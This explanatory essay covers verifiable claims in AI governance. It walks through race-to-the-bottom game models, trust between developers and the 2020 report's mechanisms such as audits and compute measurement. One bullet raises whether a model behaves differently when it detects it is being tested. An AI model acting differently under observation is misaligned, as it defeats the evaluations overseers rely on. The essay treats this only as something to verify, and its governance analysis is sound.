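# Verifiable claims: how AI developers could check each other's safety, and whether that would stop a race

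## Why AI developers might want to check each other

In AI governance, a verifiable claim is a statement about an AI system or its developer that is precise enough to be false and that other people can test against evidence. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) defined the term this way in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* and proposed ten mechanisms for supporting such claims, from outside audits to secure chips. They wrote mostly with users, regulators and the public in mind, but one of their opening questions was whether a developer can verify that its competitors will follow best practices "rather than cut corners to gain an advantage".

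The developers discussed here are mainly companies, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Those that build the most capable systems are called frontier developers. They compete for customers, researchers and chips. They also spend time and money finding out whether their systems work as intended and whether criminals could misuse them. Companies can largely keep private how much they spend on this, so their rivals have to guess.

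In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the United States government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development. They said nobody was already slowing down because every company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow alone, and because the tools for pacing the whole field do not exist. People have long disagreed about whether the pressure or the lack of tools matters more.

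### Three more months of testing

Two imaginary developers, Alder and Birch, are about equally strong. Each has a new model ready to sell and engineers asking for three more months to test it. Alder's managers would like to say yes, but they know that if Alder waits and Birch does not, Birch will sign up the first big customers, who will then find it a nuisance to switch. So Alder ships its model without the extra testing, and Birch's managers, who reason the same way, ship theirs in the same week.

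Neither company has gained on the other. If both had waited, they would be in the same relative position, with better-tested products. This is a race to the bottom, in which rivals cut safety work to gain speed and all end up with more risk than any of them wanted. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes it as a collective action problem, in which everyone would do better if all cooperated, but each expects to do better by not cooperating. The paper draws on a formal race model that Armstrong and colleagues published in 2016. Alder and Birch can cooperate by both doing the testing, and still compete on price, features and talent.

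This kind of race depends on conditions that may not hold. Askell and colleagues assume that being first has at least moderate value, but they concede that it may not. A company that enters a market late can copy what the leader paid to learn, and some business research finds that latecomers often do better. Drug companies are also in a hurry, yet they do not race to the bottom on safety to the same degree. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulators, courts and customers penalize drug companies for their failures. Those pressures are weaker for AI companies, because buyers can rarely judge how safe an AI system is and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it.

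### Two explanations for cut corners

Alder may have shipped because the safety cost of three more months of testing was too high. Safety cost, also called the alignment tax or safety tax, is what a developer gives up in time, money or performance to make a system safe. Salaries and computer time are the visible part. Askell and colleagues also count the performance lost when a product is made safer, as when safety engineers limit a self-driving car to low speeds, and the products a company decides not to build, such as a facial recognition system that would erode civil liberties. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the extreme example of holding all AI systems to the level of 2010, which would remove the fear of an AI catastrophe but mean giving up so much that many developers would refuse.

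If this diagnosis is right, the remedy is to make safety work less of a burden. If engineers could do the three months of testing in a week, Alder would have little reason to skip it, whatever Birch did. Some technical researchers choose their methods with this in mind. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a method that adds synthetic text to the data a model learns from. The paper lists as advantages that the method needs no new algorithm and appears to reduce general ability only slightly, since companies are more likely to adopt techniques that are simple to implement and leave a model's abilities intact.

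The other answer is that Alder's managers would gladly have paid for the testing if they had known that Birch was paying too. They skipped it because they feared being the only one to wait. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a plain-language companion to the paper by Askell and colleagues, says that developers are more likely to take precautions if they are confident that their competitors will do the same. If this is right, the remedy is to make safety work checkable, so that Alder can find out what Birch is doing.

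Simple arithmetic shows the difference between the two. Askell and colleagues set out the choice in a table, using letters for the payoffs. The table here replaces the letters with invented scores for Alder, where higher is better. Birch's scores are the same with the roles swapped.

| What Alder does | Birch tests | Birch ships at once |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for three months | 10 | 2 |
| Ships at once, if a head start is worth little | 8 | 4 |
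| Ships at once, if a head start is worth a lot | 12 | 4 |

Let *p* be the probability that Alder's managers assign to Birch testing. Testing is then worth 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 8*p*. If a head start is worth little, shipping is worth 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 + 4*p*, and testing is the better choice whenever *p* is above one half. In this case the second diagnosis is right. Alder wants to test, and good evidence that Birch will test too is enough to persuade it, as long as Alder gets that evidence before it decides. An audit that appears half a year after both releases can only help with the next model.

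Now suppose a head start is worth a lot. Shipping is worth 4 + 8*p*, which beats testing by two points at every value of *p*, so Alder would ship even if it could see everything Birch did. Making testing less burdensome does help. If that raises Alder's payoff from testing by three points, the top row reads 13 and 5, and Alder tests no matter what Birch does.

Both diagnoses may be true of the same company, and the remedies also affect each other. In the milder case, where a head start is worth little, taking one point off the cost of testing lowers the confidence Alder needs from one half to one quarter. Askell and colleagues make the same point in general terms. They separate trust from the four other conditions they think favour cooperation, all of which concern payoffs, but note that better payoffs make a rival more likely to cooperate and so raise trust in it.

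The case for checking is stronger when we consider that Alder and Birch will release many models. Even where a head start is worth a lot, Alder gains only two points by cheating once (12 instead of 10), and it loses six in every later round (4 instead of 10) if Birch responds by giving up testing too. The threat of that loss could deter Alder from cheating, but only if Birch would find out.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study a more careful version of this, in which two firms choose their speed at every moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster would end both firms' profits. When firms can temporarily hide their newest capabilities, restraint is harder to sustain because a firm that cheats can build up a lead before its rival can react, which supports the second diagnosis. But they also find that when the risk of disaster is low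 enough, and under a further condition on how much the firms discount the future, both race for ever even though each can see exactly what the other is doing.

Laboratory evidence is also mixed on whether distrust drives unsafe development. Participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adjusted their choices to their opponent's earlier ones, as people worried about a rival's conduct would. They also chose the unsafe option more readily when they were behind, and a player who is behind has a reason to take risks even against an opponent known to be careful. A stylised game can show only so much about a company with a board and investors, but this result is some evidence that distrust is not the only reason developers take risks.

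### What a rival could check

Any developer can publish the sentence "We take safety seriously," and nobody can refute it. A more checkable claim, invented here as an example, would be "Before release, an outside laboratory gave this model 500 requests for help with breaking into a computer network, and the model complied with six." It specifies who ran the test, when, what they tested for, and the result. If the laboratory ran only 50 requests, or ran them a month after release, the claim is false, and someone with the right access could show that. Brundage and colleagues list typical claims that range from fairly exact (we will keep to the data usage protocols we have specified) to far too broad (we will act in line with society's interests).

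Verification means gathering and weighing evidence on whether such a claim is true, and it seldom produces certainty. Computer scientists use "formal verification" for something much stricter, a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property. Almost nothing Alder wants to know about Birch can be proved this way, so Alder can only hope for evidence strong enough to change *p*.

Precise claims are narrow. A model that refused 494 requests out of 500 may still be dangerous in ways the laboratory never thought to test, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that narrow properties, which are easier to verify, tend to be the ones society cares less about. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power handle this by breaking a broad claim ("this plant is safe") into smaller ones and spelling out how each piece of evidence supports the broad claim. This lets critics see the gaps in the argument,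 though it does not fill them.

What Alder might want to verify about Birch falls under three headings, and evidence on one says little about the others.

- **A property of a model.** Does Birch's new system help a novice carry out a cyberattack? Does it behave the same when it has signs that someone is testing it? Anyone with enough access to the model can investigate, so a claim of this kind is often the easiest to check.
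- **The conduct of the developer.** Did Birch finish its tests before it released the model, and did its managers act on the results? A good score on a finished model does not settle this. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that harm can arise from a model that a company uses only internally and never sells, and they would have auditors look at security practices and at how decisions get made as well as at products.
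- **The amount of compute used.** Compute is the computing power that goes into training or running an AI system, usually counted in operations. If Birch has far more of it than its declared projects could use up, it may have a project it has not declared. The counting is awkward, since one operation on low-precision numbers asks less of a chip than one on high-precision numbers, and in 2020 developers had no common standard for reporting it.

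The choice among these matters a good deal for a race. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models companies that decide how much of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. Three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule on research effort would slow them to 69 months. Checking that every company does its safety work is a separate task from checking its speed, and it leaves each company just as eager to speed up. Even if a rule made all three raise the share of compute they give to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the probability of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to about 54 percent, compared with 4 percent under the common rule on research effort. Gan takes the 75 percent from someone else's worked scenario and offers none of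 these figures as a forecast, but the direction of the result does not depend on them.

### Seeing, checking and making someone comply

Transparency means making information about a developer's operations or systems available, inside or outside the company. People often use the word as if it meant verification, but Birch could publish two hundred pages about its tests and Alder still would not know whether they are accurate. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues complain that public documents rarely give the exact conditions of a test, and that a reader cannot tell whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

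Verification also does not require a developer to publish much. An auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement can read Birch's internal records and publish only a conclusion, much as financial auditors do. This is useful between rivals, because the details that would prove Birch is being careful are often the ones it least wants Alder to have. Competitors who swap unpublished research plans may also run into antitrust law, which forbids companies to collude.

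Enforcement means making a developer keep its word or penalizing it for failing to. A regulator can do that with fines and a court with damages. Verification only establishes whether the developer has kept its word. In arms control, inspectors can report that a state has violated a treaty, but no authority stands above states to compel them to comply. Other governments have to respond, with sanctions or with weapons of their own, and sometimes they do very little. Brundage and colleagues cite the Syrian government's use of chemical weapons against civilians, which brought minimal consequences. But without inspectors, a government that suspects its rival of secretly building a forbidden weapon has a reason to build one too.

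Alder and Birch are in a milder position because both answer to national laws, but where those laws don't apply, the only penalty for cheating may be that the other side starts cheating too. Frontier companies have begun to argue about which of these things they need. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes giving outside evaluators continuous, nearly employee-level access to each company, and calls this the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable. He treats limits on speed as a separate step that needs agreement across the industry and, in some forms, help from governments.

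The 2019 and 2020 proposals assume that much of the race comes from companies that would hold back if they could see their rivals doing the same. If that is right, audits, inspections and measurements of compute could slow a race that cheaper safety work alone would not. If companies are instead racing for the prize of being first, they could verify everything about each other and still keep racing. Which explanation is right, and can anyone yet check developers well enough to find out?

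## From the cost of safety to trust between rivals, 2013 to 2019

Researchers had described a race to the bottom on AI safety years before anyone proposed that developers check each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model in which teams cut precautions even though each correctly predicts how careful the others will be. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University, issued it as a technical report, and *AI & Society* published a version in 2016. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield described the same kind of race in 2019 and put trust first on their list of things that could prevent it.

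### A race without suspicion

In the 2013 model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI, which the paper assumes will be immensely powerful. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

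A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Total safety always lowers a team's score by one point, and μ determines how much that point matters. If μ is 1, one point is the whole gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams, so a weak team can overtake a strong one by skipping precautions. If μ is 10, one point is a tenth of the gap, and skipping precautions seldom changes the winner.

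Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to a state in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, because organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. In that state, nothing distinguishes the teams, so they all choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. This is an equilibrium if no team can gain by reducing its own precautions by a tiny amount, ε.

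- **What the team gains.** Its score rises by ε, which raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, whatever the number of teams. Winning is worth *s* to it on average and a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so replacing a rival as winner adds *se*. The expected gain is ε*se*/μ.
- **What the team loses.** With probability 1/*n* it would have won anyway, and its AI is now more likely by ε to end in disaster. The expected loss is ε/*n*.

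At the equilibrium the two are equal, so *se*/μ = 1/*n*, and therefore

*s* = μ/(*ne*).

This matches the solution in the paper. Since a safety level cannot exceed 1, every team takes total precautions whenever μ is at least *ne*. When μ is lower, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(*ne*). If μ and *e* both equal 1, two teams each settle at a safety level of 1/2, and the probability of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, the safety level falls to 1/5 and the probability of disaster rises to 80 percent.

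Alder and Birch can stand in for the two teams. When *e* is 1, a team's payoff is its chance of winning multiplied by its safety level, so each gets 0.25 at the equilibrium. Each would get 0.5 if both took total precautions. But if Alder knows for certain that Birch is taking every precaution, it can lower its own safety level to 0.9, which raises its chance of winning from 50 to 59.5 percent and its payoff to about 0.54. Its best choice is a safety level of about 0.82. Birch can make the same calculation. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that in practice each team might cut safety a little, see the other do the same, and cut a little more until they reach the equilibrium.

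So this race can happen without mistrust, although mistrust would make it worse. If Alder wrongly believed that Birch was taking no precautions, Alder's best choice would be a safety level of one third. An accurate report on Birch would bring Alder back up to one half, but no report on its own could bring both companies to a safety level of 1.

A large enough μ does end the race, without any verification. The outcome depends on the size of the safety penalty relative to the spread in capability, so halving the penalty for total safety has the same effect as doubling μ. With μ and *e* at 1, halving it is enough to end the race between Alder and Birch, while five teams would need to cut it by four fifths. Armstrong and colleagues doubted that anyone could do much about μ, which they thought the technology would largely determine. They suggested steering research towards approaches in which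 taking risks brings little advantage.

Lower enmity helps too. If *e* falls from 1 to 0.5, the two-team race ends and the risk with five teams drops from 80 to 60 percent. The paper recommends building trust between groups, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging projects. In the model, this kind of trust works by making teams mind a rival's victory less, and it gives them no information about the rival's precautions. The paper adds that friendlier teams could also agree to move away from the equilibrium, but it does not model such agreements. Each party would have a reason to break one, as Alder does when Birch takes every precaution, so it would matter a good deal whether anyone noticed the breach.

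### When teams know how strong they are

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams do know capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x*/(*ne* − *e* + 1), capped at 1, so weak teams take the biggest risks. If every team knows everyone's capability, the danger depends on Δ, the gap between the top two. To overtake the leader, the runner-up would have to set its safety level Δ below the leader's *s*. Winning that way would be worth *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The leader can therefore set its safety level as high as Δ/*e*, again capped at 1, without giving the runner-up a reason to fight, which means a leader with a close rival takes few precautions.

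The table gives the probability of disaster that follows from the paper's formulas when enmity is 1.

| Spread of capability (μ) | Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 2 | 0% | 5% | 19% |
| 5 | 5 | 0% | 17% | 39% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities. The lower rows also show that once teams know capabilities, the race does not end completely even if safety barely slows them down, because a weak winner or a close finish is always possible. The risk does keep shrinking as μ grows. With milder enmity, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. For five teams with μ at 1 and *e* at 0.5, the risk is 72 percent when each team knows only its own capability and 67 percent when all teams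 know everyone's.

These results concern information about teams' capability, not their safety levels. Many later proposals would have developers report how much compute they use, from which rivals could infer something about their capability. In this model, that could make a close race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues concede in a footnote that secrecy can also make it harder for teams to trust each other and reach any agreement they might need.

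The model has a single finish line and a prize for one winner, and it leaves out customers, courts and regulators. It shows that developers could race without distrusting each other. Whether real companies would do so depends on how much speed they gain by skipping precautions, which the model takes as given.

### From the Prisoner's Dilemma to the Stag Hunt

In his doctoral dissertation, *Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage (2019) wrote that Armstrong and colleagues were the first he knew of to analyse an AI race formally. He thought they had implicitly treated it as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if both had kept quiet.

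Brundage suggested that governments developing AI might instead be in a Stag Hunt. In this game, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each would rather hunt the stag if the other does too, so the obstacle is doubt about whether the other will. In the payoff table for Alder and Birch, a small head start produces a Stag Hunt and a large one produces a Prisoner's Dilemma.

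Brundage gave several reasons for taking the hopeful version seriously. Many countries can use the same AI at once, so one country's gain need not be another's loss. Governments could develop some of it jointly. A country that fell behind might still be able to defend itself, and since the contest would last for years, each side could respond if the other began to cut corners. He called the analysis preliminary and far from conclusive. But if he was right, governments could avoid a dangerous race by credibly signaling their intentions, which would not work in a Prisoner's Dilemma played once.

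### Why customers, courts and regulators may not be enough

The 2019 paper by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield extended this line of thought to companies. Askell had presented the argument in a talk at Harvard that April. The Berkman Klein Center's announcement of the talk, *Having our cake and eating it too* (2019), included the question of why this kind of race is not more common in other private markets. In most industries, three outside pressures make careful development profitable, and the paper examines why each may be weaker for AI.

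Customers have trouble judging a neural network (the kind of program behind most modern AI) because even its makers struggle to explain its decisions. Customers could wait to see which products fail, but some failures may be irreversible. A company can also misjudge its own system and so invest too little in safety.

Courts can make a company pay for harm only if someone can trace the harm to it. Askell and colleagues give the example of people gradually losing trust in what they read online, for which it may be hard to hold any one company liable. Harm can also fall on people not yet born, who cannot sue. A disaster could cost more than a company or its insurer could pay, and a company that can lose no more than it owns has less reason to worry about damage beyond that amount.

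Askell and colleagues treat regulation as one of the main ways to prevent a race, despite its drawbacks. A company might want to prevent abuse of its product but find that the safeguards cost more than they bring in, unless the law requires them of every company. Askell and colleagues note that Microsoft had asked for regulation of facial recognition. The drawbacks are that regulators need detailed knowledge of a technology that changes quickly, companies can move to another country if they dislike the rules, and badly designed rules can increase risk.

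All three pressures would weaken further if AI progress came in a sudden leap. A company that got ten years ahead of its rivals in cyberattack and defence would have little reason to wait for market feedback, and lawsuits would come too late.

Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit. They do not believe this, and they worry that saying it could help make it true, but the assumption lets them study a bad case. They also doubt that being first is an advantage, but assume it for a similar reason. A leader might win patents and secure scarce chips, data and researchers, while a latecomer can enter once the rules are clearer. They describe the paper as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios, not a prediction.

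It also questions whether the race has an end. Armstrong and colleagues modeled a race with one winner, but AI companies may instead compete indefinitely to stay ahead. That would make cooperation easier, as repeated releases do for Alder and Birch, but very fast progress would make the contest more like a single round.

Cooperation between companies can also harm everyone else. A price war is a collective action problem for the sellers, who would all earn more if they kept prices high, and antitrust law exists partly to stop them from cooperating to do so. Askell and colleagues confine their argument to cases in which competition pushes safety below the level that both the public and the companies would prefer.

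### Trust is one factor of five

The paper's central calculation is the one that Alder's managers made about the extra testing, with *p* again the probability that Birch takes care. Let *a* be Alder's payoff if both take care, *b* if Alder alone does, *c* if Birch alone does, and *d* if neither does. Alder should take care if

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

When *a* is greater than *c* and *d* is greater than *b*, this rearranges to

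*p* > (*d* − *b*) / [(*a* − *c*) + (*d* − *b*)].

The right-hand side is the least trust Alder needs for care to make sense. If *c* is greater than *a*, as when a head start is worth a lot, and *d* is still greater than *b*, no amount of trust is enough.

Askell and colleagues derive five factors from the calculation, one for each letter. The last column sorts them by the two remedies, checking and cheaper safety.

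| Factor | What it means for Alder | Letter | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High Trust | Birch seems more likely to take care | *p* | Checking |
| Shared Upside | Both taking care is worth more | *a* | Cheaper safety |
| Low Exposure | Taking care alone does less damage to Alder | *b* | Cheaper safety, or checking that exposes a careless rival early |
| Low Advantage | Cutting corners while Birch takes care gains less | *c* | Penalties, which need checking |
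| Shared Downside | Both cutting corners is worse | *d* | Better knowledge of what could go wrong |

The sorting is rough because the factors affect each other. In its companion to the paper, OpenAI puts cheaper precautions under Low Advantage. Cheaper precautions raise *a* and *b* without changing *c*, but since Alder compares *a* with *c*, raising *a* has much the same effect as lowering *c*.

OpenAI's examples of Low Exposure and Low Advantage come from manufacturing. Electronics makers had to stop using lead solder to sell in the European Union, so a firm that complied lost little if another did not. A firm that ignores the standard for USB connectors makes a plug that fits almost no devices. Neither case requires much trust between rivals, because a firm that ignores the standard loses sales even if its rivals do nothing.

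Trust is the first of the paper's five factors, but the other four concern payoffs, so the paper does not attribute the race to distrust alone. It supports the view that developers may race partly because they cannot see each other's restraint, but not that seeing it would always be enough to prevent a race.

The paper stresses that trust can grow or collapse by itself. A company that sees a rival trusting it more has reason to trust more in return, and the same happens in reverse. Some forgiveness is therefore useful, so that one misread action does not start a collapse. Askell and colleagues also admit that it is too simple to assume companies either take care or don't. Real companies take care to different degrees, and it may be unclear whether one has broken an agreement.

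### Four strategies

The paper derives four strategies from the five factors. One is to promote accurate beliefs about the risks of AI and about how much companies' interests overlap. If several companies privately worry about the same danger, each needs to know that the others do. Askell and colleagues point to the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, whose signatories committed to avoiding an arms race, and warn that hostile talk of a race can bring one about.

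Another strategy is joint research. Companies could share safety datasets, agree on common tests, and develop defences against faked audio and video, as long as they stay within antitrust law. Solving a safety problem together makes safety cost less for all of them, and working side by side builds trust by letting each company see what the others are doing.

Opening development to oversight is the strategy closest to verification. Users need information to choose products and governments need it to supervise them. Where no regulation exists, companies also need to be able to show one another that they are following appropriate norms. The paper lists several ways to do this:

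- publish the principles and procedures behind important decisions
- explain why the company released or withheld a system
- describe in accessible terms how particular systems work
- let outsiders visit the laboratory
- let outsiders examine a system in detail, for example by paying them to find flaws or by publishing its code

Askell and colleagues argue that such openness could increase trust, make a company less afraid of careless rivals, and reduce the temptation to cheat. They compare the situation to autonomous weapons, where some of those involved had cited the difficulty of monitoring as a reason not to accept strict rules. An inability to check may therefore be preventing agreements that all sides would otherwise want.

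The paper prefers gradual steps to full transparency, which it considers neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. Companies should not release private data or systems that criminals could easily misuse, and they have legitimate reasons to protect code tied to their own infrastructure. Under the gradual approach, one company would open up a little, then wait for the other to do the same before going further, so neither would have much to gain by cheating at any one stage.

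The list is weak because most of its items are disclosures, which Alder would have to take on trust. A laboratory visit or an outside search for flaws provides better evidence, but the paper does not specify who would do the checking, what access they would have, or how Alder would know that Birch had shown them everything.

The remaining strategy is to reward high standards and penalize low ones. Companies and researchers can praise or criticize developers, governments and charities can offer money, and the law can forbid some kinds of development. A more unusual suggestion is to give careful developers early access to the newest computing hardware. Unlike openness, these incentives change the payoffs directly, but someone still has to determine which developers deserve them.

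Nuclear power is the paper's best example of companies checking each other. After the accident at Three Mile Island in the United States, the nuclear industry set up and funded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares the results within the industry. Observers generally consider it more successful than Responsible Care, a self-regulation programme in the American chemical industry. Askell and colleagues suggest this may be because the institute has an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency that can impose meaningful sanctions. So the precedent supports inspection backed by a regulator, but AI companies had no comparable regulator in 2019, and power stations don't race each other to release new products.

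### The meetings of 2019

Some of the people who would have to cooperate were already meeting. In January 2019 the Future of Life Institute (2019), a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, brought together researchers from universities and companies in Puerto Rico to discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can learn and work across a wide variety of tasks. Cussins (2019), in *Strategy Workshop Summary*, describes a session there on what advice to give "Bob", the leader of a company trying to build AGI. In a role-play exercise, people complained that they had too few tools even in powerful positions, and that poor coordination made it harder to act decisively.

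The workshop that led to the 2020 report on verifiable claims followed in April. In June the Foresight Institute, another nonprofit, held a one-day meeting in San Francisco called "Toward Cooperation", with participants from OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain. Duettmann, Karp and colleagues (2019) summarise its sessions in *Artificial General Intelligence*. In one session, Brian Tse of Oxford proposed direct partnerships between Chinese and foreign laboratories. He reasoned that AI researchers share practices and values across borders, and that technical exchanges could continue even when governments were at odds.

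Pindar Wong, who chaired a session on trade and AI, proposed "Proof of Training", which was closer to verification. Developers would keep standard mathematical records of how they trained their systems, and each record would generate a digital token. The others could see from a sudden jump in one side's tokens that it was pulling ahead, even if it had followed every agreed procedure, and governments could then try to calm the situation. The proposal was a sketch, and nobody had settled how large a gap would be tolerable. It would also have given rivals the kind of information about capability that worried Armstrong and colleagues.

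Other proposals dealt with the prize for winning, including a legal instrument that would let AI companies credibly commit to sharing any profits above some very high level. In the 2013 model's terms, this would lower enmity, because losing to a rival that shares its profits is less bad. At the same meeting, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute reported that the Puerto Rico conference had produced more than two dozen project ideas. At least a dozen had no clear leader or institution, and he thought the field lacked people to run projects more than it lacked ideas.

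Developers did cooperate on one practical matter in 2019, how to release AI systems that write text. Early that year OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, because it feared that people would use it for spam and fake news. According to Brundage, who was directly involved, OpenAI then discussed such models with Facebook, Salesforce, the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington. It also began to urge developers to notify each other before publishing similar systems, which they could do without letting anyone else inspect their models.

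## The 2020 report on mechanisms for verifiable claims

In April 2019, 35 people from universities, AI companies and nonprofits met in San Francisco to discuss trust in AI development. A year later, 59 authors, including some who had attended, published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. Brundage and colleagues had planned to write about trust in general, and they brought in new authors to fill gaps in expertise. Reviewers' comments on the drafts led them to narrow the subject in stages to whether outsiders can check developers' claims.

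The narrower subject mostly leaves out motives, which matter between rivals. Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021), in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, a short update of the report in *Science*, distinguish trust in a machine from trust in people. A machine mainly has to work reliably, while people also need good motives and integrity, and the update treats motives as mostly outside its scope. An auditor can tell Alder that Birch tested its last model, but whether Birch will test the next one depends partly on what its managers want.

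By 2020 more than 80 organisations had published ethical principles for AI, but these were not binding and were usually too vague to check. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER), where several of the authors worked, presented the report as a way to move beyond such principles. In CSER's announcement, *Leading researchers co-author unique report proposing ten mechanisms*, Haydn Belfield, a lead author, said that almost all developers wanted to act responsibly but did not know what they could concretely do. Not knowing what to do would be a third explanation for why developers cut corners, besides cost and distrust, but the announcement gives no evidence for Belfield's claim.

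Brundage and colleagues had four kinds of reader in mind. A user might want to know how private a translation service is, and a regulator might need to trace the cause of a self-driving car crash. An academic might want to study large AI systems without a company's computing resources, and a developer might wonder whether its competitors "will follow best practices". They argue that a lack of verifiable claims could start or worsen a race to the bottom, but they take this argument from the 2019 paper by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield and do not test it. Most of their proposals would help users and regulators at least as much as rival developers, so each needs to be examined separately for what Alder could learn from it.

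The report makes one recommendation for each of its ten mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Who should act | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits | Developers, governments and civil society groups | Set up a task force on how to run and fund audits |
| Red teaming | Developers | Run exercises, and share methods and tools |
| Bias and safety bounties | Developers | Try them out |
| Incident sharing | Developers | Reveal more about failures, partly through joint channels |
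| Audit trails | Standards bodies, universities and industry | Write requirements for safety-critical uses of AI |
| Interpretability | Developers and funders | Support research that helps auditors and risk assessors |
| Privacy-preserving machine learning | Developers | Build, share and use tools, and measure them against common standards |
| Secure hardware | Industry and universities | Develop security features for AI chips, or agree how best to use existing ones |
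| Compute measurement | One or more AI companies | Account for the compute in a single project in great detail |
| Compute for academics | Governments | Pay for much more of it |

These requests are modest. Most call for research, trials or sharing, and none would commit a developer to an outside check by a certain date. OpenAI said in its announcement that it would look to adopt several of the mechanisms, but did not say which or when.

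### Claims, arguments and evidence

Brundage and colleagues organise all this evidence using a method called Claims, Arguments, Evidence, which engineers in aviation and nuclear power use to break a broad claim into smaller ones. Engineers use it to write an assurance case, a documented argument that a system has some important property. In some industries, a regulator must find the case convincing before granting a safety certificate.

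A claim is a statement about the system. Evidence can come from tests, the design, records of how engineers built the system, past experience or formal analysis. The engineers must explicitly state the argument that links the evidence to the claim. Smaller claims that support a larger one are called subclaims, and a claim made without support is called an assumption.

Suppose Birch claims that the language model it sells complies with fewer than 3 percent of requests for help breaking into computer networks. Its evidence is a test in which an outside laboratory sent the model 500 such requests and the model complied with six. A small assurance case for this claim, invented here, could look like this.

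| Subclaim | Evidence | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| The tested model complies with fewer than 3 percent of requests like the laboratory's | The laboratory's log, with 6 compliances in 500 | If the true rate were 3 percent, a result this low would occur less than once in a hundred such tests |
| The laboratory's requests resemble those that criminals will send | Notes on how the laboratory wrote them, and a red team's attempts to get further by rewording them | Experts on cybercrime judge that the requests are realistic |
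| The model on sale is the one the laboratory tested | Digital fingerprints of both files, which are short codes computed from their contents | Two files with the same fingerprint are, for practical purposes, identical |

An argument can be probabilistic, qualitative or deterministic, and this case has one of each. It also includes the assumption that Birch will not loosen the filters around the model after release.

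Alder's engineers can now say exactly what they doubt. They might be 99 percent sure of the laboratory's statistics, 80 percent sure that its requests are realistic and 98 percent sure that the files match. If these doubts are independent, the engineers can be about 78 percent sure that the whole case holds. Thousands more requests of the same kind would barely raise that figure, because the statistics are already the strongest part. If a second group of experts raised confidence that the requests are realistic to 90 percent, the total would rise to about 87 percent. The method does not supply these percentages, which are Alder's own guesses.

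### Third-party audits

Birch has good reasons not to show Alder the laboratory's log, which may contain commercial secrets, personal data, or tricks that criminals could copy. Brundage and colleagues accept such reasons but point out that they can also give a developer a motive to avoid scrutiny. They propose third-party audits, in which an independent auditor examines the confidential material and reports whether the developer's claims or conduct meet a stated standard. The audit could cover privacy protection, safety testing, security, or the sources of a developer's data and labour.

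They describe four forms it could take:

- **A body with government backing** has the power to investigate developers and penalize them.
- **Government agencies** carry out the whole audit inside government, with more than one agency taking part.
- **A private expert organisation**, or a group of them, does the work.
- **The developer audits itself** and publishes some or all of the results.

A self-audit would do little to reassure Alder, since Birch would choose the auditors and decide what to publish. A private auditor could offer more reassurance, but someone has to pay it. The report mentions that the audited company, large companies in the industry or taxpayers could pay, and leaves the choice to the proposed task force. If Birch pays, the auditor may worry about losing a customer. In financial accounting, reputation offers some protection, because companies prefer auditors whom others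 find credible. But in 2020 nobody had established how to audit an AI system, so it would have been hard to tell a good auditor from a lenient one. Governments could license auditors after standard training, but Brundage and colleagues doubt a general licence would work because AI methods and uses vary so much. They think a licence for a narrower specialty might work.

They also discuss a "regulatory market", which Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield, two of the report's authors, had proposed in 2019. The government would decide on an outcome, such as a certain level of safety in an industry, and private organisations would compete to design and carry out the oversight needed to achieve it. Officials would then not have to master every new technique. However, if Birch could choose its own overseer, the overseers might compete by being lenient, and the race to the bottom would move from the developers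 to the people checking them. The government would still have to check whether the industry had achieved the outcome. Brundage and colleagues regard private auditing as a complement to government regulation.

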